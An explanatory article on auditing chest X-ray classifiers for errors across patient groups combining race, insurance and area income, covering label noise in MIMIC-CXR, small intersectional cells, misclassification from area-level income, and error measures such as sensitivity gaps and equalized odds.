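# Intersectional fairness audits of medical image classifiers by race, insurance and income

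## What the audit measures and why patient attributes are combined

An intersectional fairness audit checks whether a medical image classifier makes more errors for patients who share several attributes, such as Black patients who live in low-income areas and have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The classifier is a program that takes an image, usually a chest X-ray in published audits, and outputs which findings are present. The auditor runs it on images that are already labeled, sorts the patients into groups and compares the errors. If a hospital uses the classifier to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, ill patients whose disease it misses have to wait, and most of them will belong to one group if the misses are concentrated there.

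### Scores, thresholds and labels

Most of these classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples. In *CheXclusion*, an early audit of chest X-ray classifiers, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network that gives each image 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each label, such as pneumonia, fracture or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to pick a threshold and treat every score at or above it as a yes.

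There is no single right way to pick the threshold. The CheXclusion team chose, for each label, the threshold that best balanced catching the finding against avoiding false alarms on a separate set of images. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, set theirs so that the classifier caught 80 percent of the images with the finding. Moving the threshold changes the error rates without changing the network, so an audit of error rates tests both together.

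The auditor also needs correct labels for the images, and few projects can pay radiologists to re-read a few hundred thousand of them. The usual substitute is software that extracts labels from the radiologists' original reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes running two rule-based programs on the reports for MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. One program, CheXpert, searches each report for every mention of a finding, including abbreviations, and uses the surrounding words to classify the mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It then merges the mentions into one label per finding, and leaves the label blank if the report never mentions that finding.

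Audits differ in how they treat "uncertain" and blank labels. The CheXclusion team counted both as negative. Lotfinia and colleagues counted blanks as negative and left out the uncertain cases, while *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* leaves out both. These choices determine who counts as a patient without the finding, which makes false alarm rates hard to compare across audits.

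The labels are also wrong fairly often, and how often depends on the finding. A radiologist hand-labelled 687 reports for Johnson and colleagues. For pleural effusion, the software found 98 percent of the mentions, and 97 percent of its hits were correct. For "no finding", the label for an X-ray with nothing wrong, only 38 percent of its hits were correct. This figure is low because the sample was deliberately heavy on disease. Only 30 reports were truly "no finding", so wrongly giving that label to about 6 percent of the other 657 was enough to outnumber the correct hits. The software labels a third of the full dataset "no finding", and there the same error rate would make a much smaller share of those labels wrong.

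The labels did worse when checked against the images themselves. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to judge the labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images. One agreed with 52 percent of the labels and the other with 59 percent, although for "no finding" they agreed with 85 and 80 percent. In one case, the software had recorded pneumonia even though the report read "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

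Radiologists who see only the image can also be wrong, because they lack the patient's history. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists label MIMIC-CXR images and their reports separately. Agreement between image and report findings, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.45 for pleural effusion and 0.08 for consolidation, the filling of air spaces in the lung. Newer software may read reports better, but that needs its own evidence. *Med-AR* (2026) extracts labels with large language models and compares seven of them, but it has no expert labels to check against, so it could miss mistakes that all seven share.

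An "error" in an audit is a disagreement between the classifier's output and the label. If the labels are less accurate for some patients than for others, the measured error rates will also be less reliable for those patients.

### Error rates from one table

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a pleural effusion according to the labels. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Classifier flags effusion | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
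|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No effusion | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The 200 patients in the top row are the positives, so the prevalence is 200/1,000, or 0.20. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, 160/200 = 0.80. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 40/200 = 0.20, and the two always sum to one. The false positive rate is the share of patients without an effusion, shown in the bottom row, whom the classifier flags, 80/800 = 0.10.

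Sensitivity uses only the top row, which counts the patients who have the disease. A group can contribute thousands of X-rays to the test data and still give a poor estimate of sensitivity if few of its patients have the disease.

Another common measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, three patients with an effusion might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without one might score 0.5 and 0.3. The patient with the effusion scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

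If every score in a second group is 0.2 lower, the order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. But at a shared threshold of 0.45, sensitivity drops from two thirds to one third, and the false positive rate drops from one half to zero. Something similar happens with real X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, tested a classifier on 1,757 MIMIC-CXR images and found that the false positive rate for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups while the AUC did not. A modest AUC difference could have gone undetected in a test set of that size.

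The label "no finding" reverses these terms. A positive is a healthy patient, so a false positive is an ill patient whom the classifier labels healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the false positive rate of "no finding" as the underdiagnosis rate.

Suppose a classifier is tested on the label "no finding" with 1,000 patients, of whom 670 are ill and 330 are healthy. If it gives the label to 134 of the ill patients, its false positive rate is 134/670 = 0.20. This is the underdiagnosis rate, and a high one means that ill people are sent home. If the classifier fails to give the label to 99 of the healthy patients, its false negative rate is 99/330 = 0.30, which is the overdiagnosis rate. For the label "pneumonia", a high false positive rate instead means that healthy people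 get needless follow-up.

Underdiagnosis in this sense is a more lenient measure than a miss on a single disease. If a patient has pneumonia and the classifier flags only an effusion, it has missed the pneumonia but has not called the patient healthy, so the case does not count as underdiagnosis. The rate also includes every ill patient in its denominator, whereas sensitivity for fractures in MIMIC-CXR is calculated from only the 1.7 percent of studies with that label. The larger denominator is especially useful for small groups. However, the rate counts a missed collapsed lung the same as a missed minor abnormality.

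### Marginal groups and cells

Disaggregated evaluation means splitting the test data by patient group and computing the same measure in each. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, credit the term to Barocas and colleagues. It usually considers one attribute at a time. The CheXclusion team compared each group's sensitivity with the median across the groups of the same attribute. On MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity was below the median for Medicaid patients on 10 of 13 findings and for Hispanic patients on 9 of 13. These are marginal groups, which include all Medicaid patients regardless of race and all Hispanic patients regardless of insurance, so the two results don't measure sensitivity for Hispanic patients on Medicaid. Reporting one attribute at a time remains common. For example, *Subgroup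 performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) gives AUC separately by race, sex, age and the angle of the X-ray.

The argument for combining attributes comes from law. Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examined cases in which US courts did not let Black women claim discrimination on the basis of race and sex together. Crenshaw criticised this "single-axis framework" for treating race and sex as mutually exclusive categories and defining discrimination in each by the experiences of its otherwise privileged members, which leaves Black women out of both. Crenshaw's term for what the framework misses is intersectionality. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) applied the idea to image classifiers and found that commercial programs for classifying gender from faces made far more errors on darker-skinned women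 than on other groups.

In an audit, the counterpart of Crenshaw's Black women is a cell, which is one combination of attribute values, such as Black and Medicaid. The table below shows how results for marginal groups can hide poor performance in a cell. The entries are sensitivities, and each of the four cells has 100 positives.

| | Medicaid | Private insurance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
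| White | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An auditor who checks race alone finds that the classifier misses two in ten ill patients in both racial groups, a sensitivity of 0.8. Checking insurance alone gives the same result. The classifier passes both checks, but it misses three in ten ill patients in two of the groups defined by race and insurance together, and one in ten in the others.

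Such exact cancellation is contrived, and dilution is the more common danger. A marginal group's sensitivity is the average of its cells' sensitivities, weighted by the number of positives in each, so a small cell with low sensitivity has little effect on it. Suppose 180 Black patients with the disease have private insurance and 20 are on Medicaid, and the classifier's sensitivity is 0.8 for the privately insured and 0.5 for those on Medicaid. It detects 144 of the privately insured patients and 10 of those on Medicaid, for an overall sensitivity of 154/200, or 0.77. If sensitivity for White patients is 0.80, the racial gap is three percentage points and few auditors would look further, although the classifier misses half of the ill Black patients on Medicaid.

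### Harm that adds up and harm specific to the combination

A cell can do badly in two quite different ways. Say sensitivity is 0.90 for White patients with private insurance, 0.85 for Black patients with private insurance and 0.80 for White patients on Medicaid. If the two disadvantages simply add up, Black patients on Medicaid should come out at 0.75, five points lower for the one and ten for the other. If the auditor finds 0.60 instead, the remaining 15 points are specific to the combination. Statisticians call this remainder the interaction:

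interaction = S(Black, Medicaid) − S(Black, private) − S(White, Medicaid) + S(White, private)

Here that is 0.60 − 0.85 − 0.80 + 0.90 = −0.15. In the table where the differences cancelled, it is −0.40, but the results for groups defined by a single attribute don't reveal it.

Additive harm is no less serious for the patient. Black patients on Medicaid are still the worst-served cell, at 0.75, and separate results for race and insurance would not show that figure. But the auditor could have predicted it from the other cells, which usually hold more data. An auditor can detect harm specific to the combination only from the cell's own patients, and the test data include few of them. Herlihy and colleagues therefore test whether a model without interaction terms already fits the error rates, to learn which kind of harm is present.

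Whether a combination of attributes shows extra harm can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the false negative rate is 5 percent for White patients with private insurance, 10 percent for both Black patients with private insurance and White patients on Medicaid, and 20 percent for Black patients on Medicaid. On an additive scale, each disadvantage adds 5 points, so the expected rate for Black patients on Medicaid is 15 percent and the other 5 points are specific to the combination. On a multiplicative scale, each disadvantage doubles the rate, so the expected rate is 20 percent and there is no excess. Both calculations are correct, so auditors who report combination-specific harm have to state which scale they used.

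Splitting patients by every attribute is impractical because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that *n* yes-or-no attributes produce 2^*n* groups, and they count 2,592 groups from a plausible list of attributes for Europe. Groups become too small to audit long before that number is reached. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that Herlihy and colleagues used, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80.

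### MIMIC-CXR

Most audits that include insurance use MIMIC-CXR. To build it, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*) identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, then collected all the chest X-rays those patients had at the hospital during those years. The database contains 377,110 images in 227,835 studies, where a study is one or more images with a single report. It covers 64,588 patients, according to MIMIC's documentation. Researchers can use the data for free after completing a training course and signing an agreement.

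Patients in MIMIC-CXR are sicker than the general public. Those with frontal images have a mean age of 57, and 60 percent of those images come from portable machines, which reflects the many emergency and intensive care admissions. An error rate measured on this hospital's patients could be quite different in a screening programme for healthy adults.

The dataset is linked to the hospital's admission records, from which researchers take race and insurance. At the time of the CheXclusion audit, the other two large datasets it used offered only age and sex. One of them, Stanford's CheXpert (which shares its name with the labelling software), has since added race and insurance fields. Of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used in 2026, only this dataset and CheXpert had both race and insurance.

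Combining attributes quickly leaves few patients in each group, even in a dataset this large. CheXclusion reports that 18.6 percent of patients with a recorded race are Black and 9.0 percent of those with recorded insurance have Medicaid. If race and insurance were unrelated, a test set of 10,000 patients would contain about 167 Black patients on Medicaid, and about three of them would have a fracture at the dataset's overall rate. Race and insurance are probably related, so the true count will differ, but the audit would still have to estimate fracture sensitivity for this group from a handful of people. Splitting those people into two income groups would leave one or two in each.

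## Assigning patients to groups by race, insurance and income

To estimate sensitivity for Black patients on Medicaid in low-income areas, an auditor first has to decide which patients belong in that group. Hospital records usually include race and insurer, which the hospital needs for administration and billing, but rarely income. Each attribute has its own errors, and an error in any of them puts the patient in the wrong group.

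Most fairness studies in healthcare focus on sex and race. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 such studies from 2020 to 2024. Sex appeared in 67 percent of them and race or ethnicity in 64 percent, but insurance appeared in only 8 percent and income in 7 percent.

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray classifiers on five public image collections in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They could compare racial groups in only two, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which also record insurance. Patients in the NIH collection from the US and PadChest from Spain could be grouped by sex and age. In VinDr, from Vietnam, more than 83 percent of the test patients lacked a recorded sex or age, so the team formed no groups. None of the five collections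 records patients' incomes, so an auditor has to get income figures from another source.

### Race

MIMIC's race data are self-reported. Patients in the Boston hospital's emergency department choose either a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese" (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023, *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*). If a clerk fills in the field instead, it records how someone else sees the patient, which can differ from the patient's own answer. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that people's own answers can also vary with their age, their economic position and how far they have adapted to the society around them.

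In the US, Hispanic is an ethnicity that can go with any race, but MIMIC has a single field for both. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used Stanford hospital data with two fields and counted everyone with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whatever their race, so a patient who was both Black and Hispanic was not counted as Black. In MIMIC, the same patient's group depends on which option they picked. The "Black" group can therefore include different people in two audits.

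Auditors often drop patients whose race is not recorded. In the Stanford data, which covered 129,633 hospital patients, the small group of unknown race had an elevated death rate, perhaps because some were too ill to answer questions when they arrived. An X-ray audit that drops such patients loses some of the sickest people in the test data. Keeping "unknown" as a separate group takes no extra effort and lets readers see whether its disease and error rates look unusual.

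Even when patients' race is recorded correctly, the categories can be too broad to show differences in a model's performance. Movva and colleagues used 418,000 emergency visits to test five scores that predict patient outcomes, such as hospital admission or a return visit within three days. They compared the scores' performance across four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and 26 narrower groups within them. Three of the scores were models that the team trained, one for each of three outcomes. In all twelve combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one narrow group had a false positive rate significantly different from that of its broad group. The same was true of AUC in six of the twelve.

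Brazilian patients, whom MIMIC counts as White, got less accurate predictions than White patients overall for all three outcomes. On several measures, the five Asian groups differed more from one another than the four broad groups did. Chance probably explains part of that spread, since some narrow groups are small, such as the 500 Korean patients and 250 Cuban patients. But the significance tests allowed for noise and for the number of comparisons, so chance doesn't explain all of it. The scores used data such as vital signs and medical history, so the differences may not be the same size for X-rays. The patients largely overlap, though, because MIMIC-CXR draws on the same emergency department.

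An X-ray auditor can't fix this by switching to the 26 groups. Only about a fifth of the patients gave a narrower group, so "Black" without further detail can include Cape Verdean patients who ticked the broader box. The narrower groups also have far too few X-rays with any given disease.

Most auditors merge racial groups. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a survey that found 14 different racial classification schemes in 60 fairness papers, none of which matched the US Census. The simplest scheme is White and non-White. In MIMIC-CXR, 32.4 percent of the X-rays with a recorded race come from non-White patients, and Black patients account for 57 percent of those. A result for "non-White patients" is therefore mostly a result for Black patients. Native American patients make up less than 1 percent of the merged group. If the classifier's sensitivity were 50 percent for them and 80 percent for everyone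 else in the group, the merged sensitivity would be only about a quarter of a percentage point below 80 percent.

"Other" is even harder to interpret, because who it includes depends on which groups the auditor lists. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list five groups, which leaves 3.8 percent as "other". Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, list only White and Black for intensive care patients at the same hospital, which leaves 22 percent as "other". Some researchers exclude these patients. The MIMIC sample in *Write It Like You See It* (2022), a study of race in clinical notes, contains only Black and White patients. Moroianu and colleagues kept only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients, so their audit has no results for Native American patients.

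### Insurance

Until 2024, the insurance field in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that links to MIMIC-CXR, had three values: Medicare, Medicaid and Other. Medicare is the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. "Other" combined patients with private insurance and patients who had none. Version 3.0 introduced separate values for private insurance, self-pay and no charge, according to the *MIMIC-IV* release notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024).

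Audits that used the older versions and compared Medicaid with "Other" were comparing it with a group that included both privately insured and uninsured patients. Most of that group probably had private insurance, since in the MIMIC sample of *Write It Like You See It*, 45 percent of patients had private insurance and 1 percent paid for themselves. But uninsured patients may have at least as much trouble getting care as Medicaid patients, and the old categories put them in the comparison group. The new categories separate them, although there are so few uninsured patients that an auditor could say little about their error rates.

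Combining insurance types can make the groups even less distinct. *Write It Like You See It* combines Medicare and Medicaid as "public" insurance, which covers 54 percent of its MIMIC patients. That group includes both people who qualified because of low income and people who qualified because of age.

Medicare coverage is mostly an indicator of age. In the intensive care data of Yang and colleagues, it covers 44 percent of all patients and 70 percent of diabetic patients over 75. A difference in classifier errors between Medicare and privately insured patients could therefore be due to age, since errors vary a great deal with age. For a classifier trained only on real images, Moroianu and colleagues found that underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR differed by up to 26 percentage points among eight groups defined by sex and race, and by up to 61 points among eight groups defined by sex and age.

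Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare out of their results for this reason. The exclusion removes 46 percent of the X-rays with recorded insurance and makes poverty among older patients very hard to detect. Some older people with low incomes have both Medicare and Medicaid, but the insurance field records only one, and just 1.5 percent of the diabetic patients over 75 are listed under Medicaid. An audit that compares Medicaid with private insurance among patients under 65 is easier to interpret, as long as its conclusions are limited to that age group.

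Missing insurance data can also bias an audit. MIMIC-IV records insurance in its table of hospital admissions, but 141,175 of its 364,627 patients came only to the emergency department and have no entry in that table. Someone who arrived with a cough, had a clear X-ray and went home may therefore have no recorded insurance. If the auditor drops such patients, the audit describes people ill enough to stay in hospital. Their disease may be more advanced and easier to see, in which case the audit would overestimate sensitivity for people who walk in.

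A patient's insurance can also change between admissions, so the auditor has to match each X-ray to the admission during which it was taken. Johnson and colleagues explain how to do this by matching the patient number and then comparing the dates. MIMIC shifts dates to hide the real ones, but it shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so each X-ray still falls within the correct admission. If an X-ray falls outside every admission, it has no insurance value, and the auditor has to choose between using the one from the nearest admission and leaving the X-ray out.

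Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use insurance as a stand-in for economic position because patients on Medicaid often have low incomes, but they call it imperfect. It misses people who earn slightly too much to qualify for Medicaid and most poor people over 65. An audit by income therefore has to measure income separately.

### Income

Hospitals seldom ask patients what they earn. Davidson, Vashisht and Butte (2022), in *From Genes to Geography, from Cells to Community, from Biomolecules to Behaviors*, write that social information often appears only in doctors' free-text notes, where researchers have trouble extracting it. Asking patients directly has had limited success. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 15 percent of participants in All of Us, a large US health research programme, had completed its survey on social circumstances.

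Auditors therefore use an area-level measure, which is a value for the patient's neighbourhood or county instead of the patient's own. They usually geocode the patient's address, which means locating it on a map, and find its census tract. Davidson and colleagues describe tracts as small, relatively permanent subdivisions of a county. The auditors then assign the tract's median household income to the patient.

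The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has gathered many such figures in its Social Determinants of Health Database. *The relationship between Social Determinants of Health (SDoH) and death* (Rangachari, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2022) describes the database, which the agency released in 2020 using federal sources such as the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The database has separate files for counties, ZIP codes and census tracts, with variables on income, education, housing, transport and health care. Each row describes one of these areas rather than a person. Coverage also varies by year. Rangachari and colleagues wanted county data for every year from 2009 to 2018 and had to discard most of the variables because some years were missing, though median household income was complete enough to keep.

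Yang and colleagues linked this database and two similar ones to MIMIC-IV. An outside auditor couldn't do the same, because the public version of MIMIC contains no addresses. The team used a government file to match each patient's ZIP code to a county. Some ZIP codes cross county lines, so the file gives the share of a ZIP code's homes in each county, and the team treated that share as the probability that a patient lived there. The team then attached the county's figures for the year closest to the admission. The linked database includes only patients with Massachusetts ZIP codes.

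The team chose counties over smaller areas to make it harder to identify patients. This is a serious limitation for an audit of income, because Massachusetts has 14 counties and the median income can therefore take at most 14 values in any one year. Suffolk County, which contains Boston, has both wealthy and very poor neighbourhoods, but all of its patients get the same median income.

The team seems to have used income data for areas smaller than counties in its fairness audit. It sorted patients into four income groups, the lowest below about $60,700 and the highest above about $92,400, with a maximum income of $250,001. Rangachari and colleagues found no US county with a median household income above $136,268 in any year from 2009 to 2018, so the $250,001 almost certainly belongs to a tract or a ZIP code. Anyone who repeats the audit with county data would get much cruder groups and can't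 expect the same results.

That audit looked at models that predict whether an intensive care patient will return to hospital within 30 days. False positive rates were higher for patients who were older, Black, female or from low-income areas. The team compared one attribute at a time, so the results don't include a rate for Black patients in low-income areas. Yang and colleagues suggest linking their database to MIMIC-CXR, which would make it possible to group X-ray patients by race and area income together.

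Patient-level data may eventually replace some of these area figures. Gu, He and Yang (2026) have released *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH*, a dataset of social and behavioural information annotated in patients' medical notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. The notes describe individual patients but include only details that a doctor or nurse thought worth recording, so a patient whose notes don't mention money could have any level of income.

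### How area-level measures shrink a gap

Sorting patients into two income groups by neighbourhood puts some of them in the wrong group, because not everyone in a poor neighbourhood is poor. These errors make the groups look more alike than they are.

Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is 0.85 for patients with higher incomes and 0.75 for patients with low incomes, a gap of 0.10. The auditor sorts the patients by area, and 30 percent of the positives in each group belong in the other one. The measured sensitivities are:

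low-income areas: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.78

higher-income areas: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.82

The measured gap is 0.04, less than half the true one. More generally, let *a* be the share of positives in the low-income areas who have higher incomes, and *b* the share of positives in the higher-income areas who have low incomes. Then:

measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true gap

If half of each group is misassigned, the measured gap is zero, whatever the true gap is. An auditor who knew *a* and *b* could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (1 − *a* − *b*). In the example, dividing by 0.4 also makes any random error in the measured gap 2.5 times as large. In MIMIC, *a* and *b* are unknown because the records don't contain personal incomes.

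Dilution can also create a difference between cells where none exists. Say the true income gap is 0.10 for both Black and White patients, but area income puts 40 percent of Black patients and 20 percent of White patients in the wrong income group. The measured gap is then 0.02 for Black patients and 0.06 for White patients. The auditor would conclude that low income matters three times as much for White patients, when the difference comes entirely from errors in the income data.

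The formula assumes that the error rate depends on the patient's own income. If the neighbourhood itself affects the error rate, for example because air pollution changes how lungs look on an X-ray, the area figure measures the right thing and that effect isn't diluted. Area data can't separate the two effects, so equal performance in rich and poor areas doesn't show that a classifier works equally well for rich and poor patients. Yang and colleagues found other signs that area figures carry little information about individuals. Models that used only these figures to predict death or readmission had AUCs below 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The team suggests imprecise area figures as one explanation. Another is that a critically ill patient's current condition matters more than their background.

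### How many positives are left

Even with perfect data on all three attributes, the cells would be small. If race and insurance are independent, as assumed earlier, about 1.7 percent of images (18.6 percent of 9.0 percent) come from Black patients on Medicaid. The table narrows the 371,858 MIMIC-CXR images that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used to a single cell, assuming that a tenth of the data is for testing and 3 percent of images show the finding.

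| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| All images | 371,858 |
| Black patients on Medicaid | about 6,200 |
| In the test set | about 620 |
| With the finding | about 19 |
| One sex only | about 9 |
| One half of the income range only | about 5 |

With five positives, sensitivity can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. One more missed case moves it by 20 points.

The independence assumption probably understates the size of this cell. In the data of Yang and colleagues, 8.9 percent of Black diabetic patients in intensive care had Medicaid, compared with 6.0 percent of all diabetic patients there. If Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were more likely to have Medicaid by the same ratio, the cell would have about 28 positives before splitting by sex and income and about 7 after. More than half of these patients probably live in the poorer half of areas, so the low-income cell would have a few more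 positives and the other cell fewer, but both would still be small.

The count also seems to overstate the available data. The percentages leave out images with no recorded race or insurance, so fewer images are usable than the count suggests. Linking the images to Massachusetts income data would remove patients from other states. MIMIC-CXR has an average of 5.7 images per patient, so the 620 test images would come from roughly 110 patients. Very ill patients often have many X-rays during one stay, so several of the 19 positive images could come from the same patient on different days.

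### Merging, dropping and choosing cells

Combining all non-White patients on Medicaid raises the number of positives from 19 to only about 32, still assuming independence. The estimate becomes somewhat steadier, but it no longer describes Black patients on Medicaid. Merging makes most sense when there is evidence that the classifier performs similarly across the merged groups, but that evidence is missing for small groups.

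Another option is to leave out cells below a minimum size, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did with groups of 15 or fewer. This removes the most extreme results, but the minimum applies to all patients in a cell, while the estimate depends on the number who have the finding. If a finding has 3 percent prevalence, a cell of 16 patients would be kept even though it would usually contain one patient with the finding or none. The rule makes more sense for underdiagnosis, the main measure in that study, because every ill patient counts towards it. If two thirds of the 16 patients are ill, the rate is based on about 11 people, and each of them changes it by about 9 percentage points.

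A stricter rule might require 100 patients and at least 5 positives. The 620 test images from Black patients on Medicaid come from roughly 110 patients, so that cell would only just pass, and dividing it by sex would leave two cells of about 55 patients that both fail. The rule would still allow a cell with only five positives, where sensitivity moves in steps of 20 points, but exclude one with four, which is hardly less informative. Any such cut-off also removes the rarest combinations first, and these are the ones the audit is largely meant to check. Readers could take a missing row to mean that the auditor found no problem there.

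*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit procedure on artificial patient records, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases. The test data contained only 30 patients who were both Black and uninsured. Across groups defined by both race and insurance, the largest difference in sensitivity or false positive rate averaged 0.70, more than for any single attribute. But the smallest of these groups had about three positives on average, so chance could produce a difference of that size. Because the team had not set a minimum group size beforehand, it ran no significance tests on these groups and reported the differences without claiming them as findings.

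Auditors can avoid some of these problems by choosing the groups before they see any error rates. Otherwise they can try several groupings and report the one with the largest or smallest gap. The number of positive cases in each group depends only on the labels and patient records, so an auditor can count them, merge categories where necessary and write down the final list of groups before running the classifier. Two categories each for race, insurance and income give eight groups, the fewest that cover all three. The drawback is that the audit leaves out any group nobody thought of beforehand.

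Asking patients and clinicians can reveal such groups. Mahamadou and colleagues asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers who might be at greater risk of harm from three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system. Their answers produced 11 groups, most of them defined by medical or social circumstances. These included patients on dialysis, patients without stable housing and young Black athletes, whose normal heart tracings can look like signs of disease. Participants also mentioned patients with limited English, a group that none of the 73 studies in the team's review had examined.

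Consultation also has gaps, because people tend to name problems they have already seen. One clinician, asked about racial minorities, couldn't think of any way the tool might treat them unfairly, but only error rates can test that impression. The people consulted may also name groups that auditors can't identify from the records, such as patients without stable housing. Language is easier to audit because MIMIC-IV includes it. About 10 percent of the intensive care patients in the data of Yang and colleagues had a primary language other than English, compared with 7 percent who had Medicaid. An auditor could count the Black patients whose primary language isn't English, though there could be very few.

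## Choosing the error measure to compare across groups

After choosing the groups, the auditor has to decide which errors to compare between them. The choice depends on how the hospital uses the classifier's output.

In triage, the classifier decides whose X-ray a radiologist reads first. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time, but a patient whose collapsed lung is missed waits at the back of the queue. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, therefore treat missed disease as the most direct safety concern in screening and triage. Sensitivity is the measure to compare across groups, or the underdiagnosis rate if the classifier only separates ill patients from healthy ones. The false positive rate should be reported with it, because a classifier that flags everyone in a group has perfect sensitivity for that group but doesn't identify which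 patients are ill.

When doctors use a classifier as a confirmatory test, the auditor should compare false positive rates and positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who truly have the finding. Suppose doctors already suspect a tumour and use the classifier to decide whether to do a biopsy. A false positive puts a healthy patient through a biopsy, while a miss may do less harm because the doctors have other reasons to keep looking.

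### What AUC leaves out

Many imaging studies compare AUC instead. It is the main measure in *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of methods for making medical image classifiers fairer. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* uses only AUC and lists this as a limitation. Researchers can calculate AUC without choosing a threshold, but a hospital still has to choose one to act on a classifier's scores.

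AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. Two groups can both have an AUC of 0.80 even if, at a 10 percent false alarm rate, sensitivity is 0.70 in the first group and only 0.30 in the second. The second group could offset this with higher sensitivity at a 30 percent false alarm rate (0.90 against 0.77), but its patients wouldn't benefit if the hospital couldn't tolerate that many false alarms.

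A group's AUC also measures only how well the classifier ranks that group's patients against one another, whereas triage puts everyone in one queue. If the classifier scores everyone in one group too low, radiologists will read their X-rays after those of less ill patients from other groups, and the group's AUC won't show it. Equal AUCs therefore don't show that a triage tool works equally well for everyone. A clear AUC difference is still worth reporting, because it means the scores separate ill from healthy patients less well in one group, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

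### Measures for comparing a few groups

The simplest measure for triage is the sensitivity gap:

sensitivity gap = highest group sensitivity − lowest group sensitivity

Researchers usually call a gap of zero "equal opportunity". However, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) and *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) use the term for equal false positive rates, so readers have to check the formula.

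*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced a stricter condition, equalized odds. It holds if the probability of a flag is the same in every group among patients with the finding, and also the same in every group among patients without it. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is:

equalized odds difference = the larger of (highest − lowest sensitivity) and (highest − lowest false positive rate)

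Suppose three groups have sensitivities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 and false positive rates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30. The range is 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.20 for the false positive rate. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two, 0.20, so an auditor who reports only that number leaves out the sensitivity gap. Reporting both ranges includes that gap, which matters most for a triage tool.

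Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value is the same in every group:

P(finding | flagged, group *g*) is equal for all *g*

Calibration within groups concerns the scores themselves:

P(finding | score = *s*, group *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and group *g*

If the classifier is calibrated for each group, 30 percent of patients who score 0.3 have the finding, both among Black patients on Medicaid and among White patients with private insurance. A doctor can then read the score the same way for everyone. However, calibration doesn't measure how many ill patients the classifier catches. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that a classifier is perfectly calibrated for a group if it gives every member the group's average. If 3 percent of a group have a collapsed lung and every patient scores 0.03,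 the classifier is calibrated but flags nobody.

The last measure looks only at the group that does worst:

worst-group miss rate = the highest false negative rate in any group

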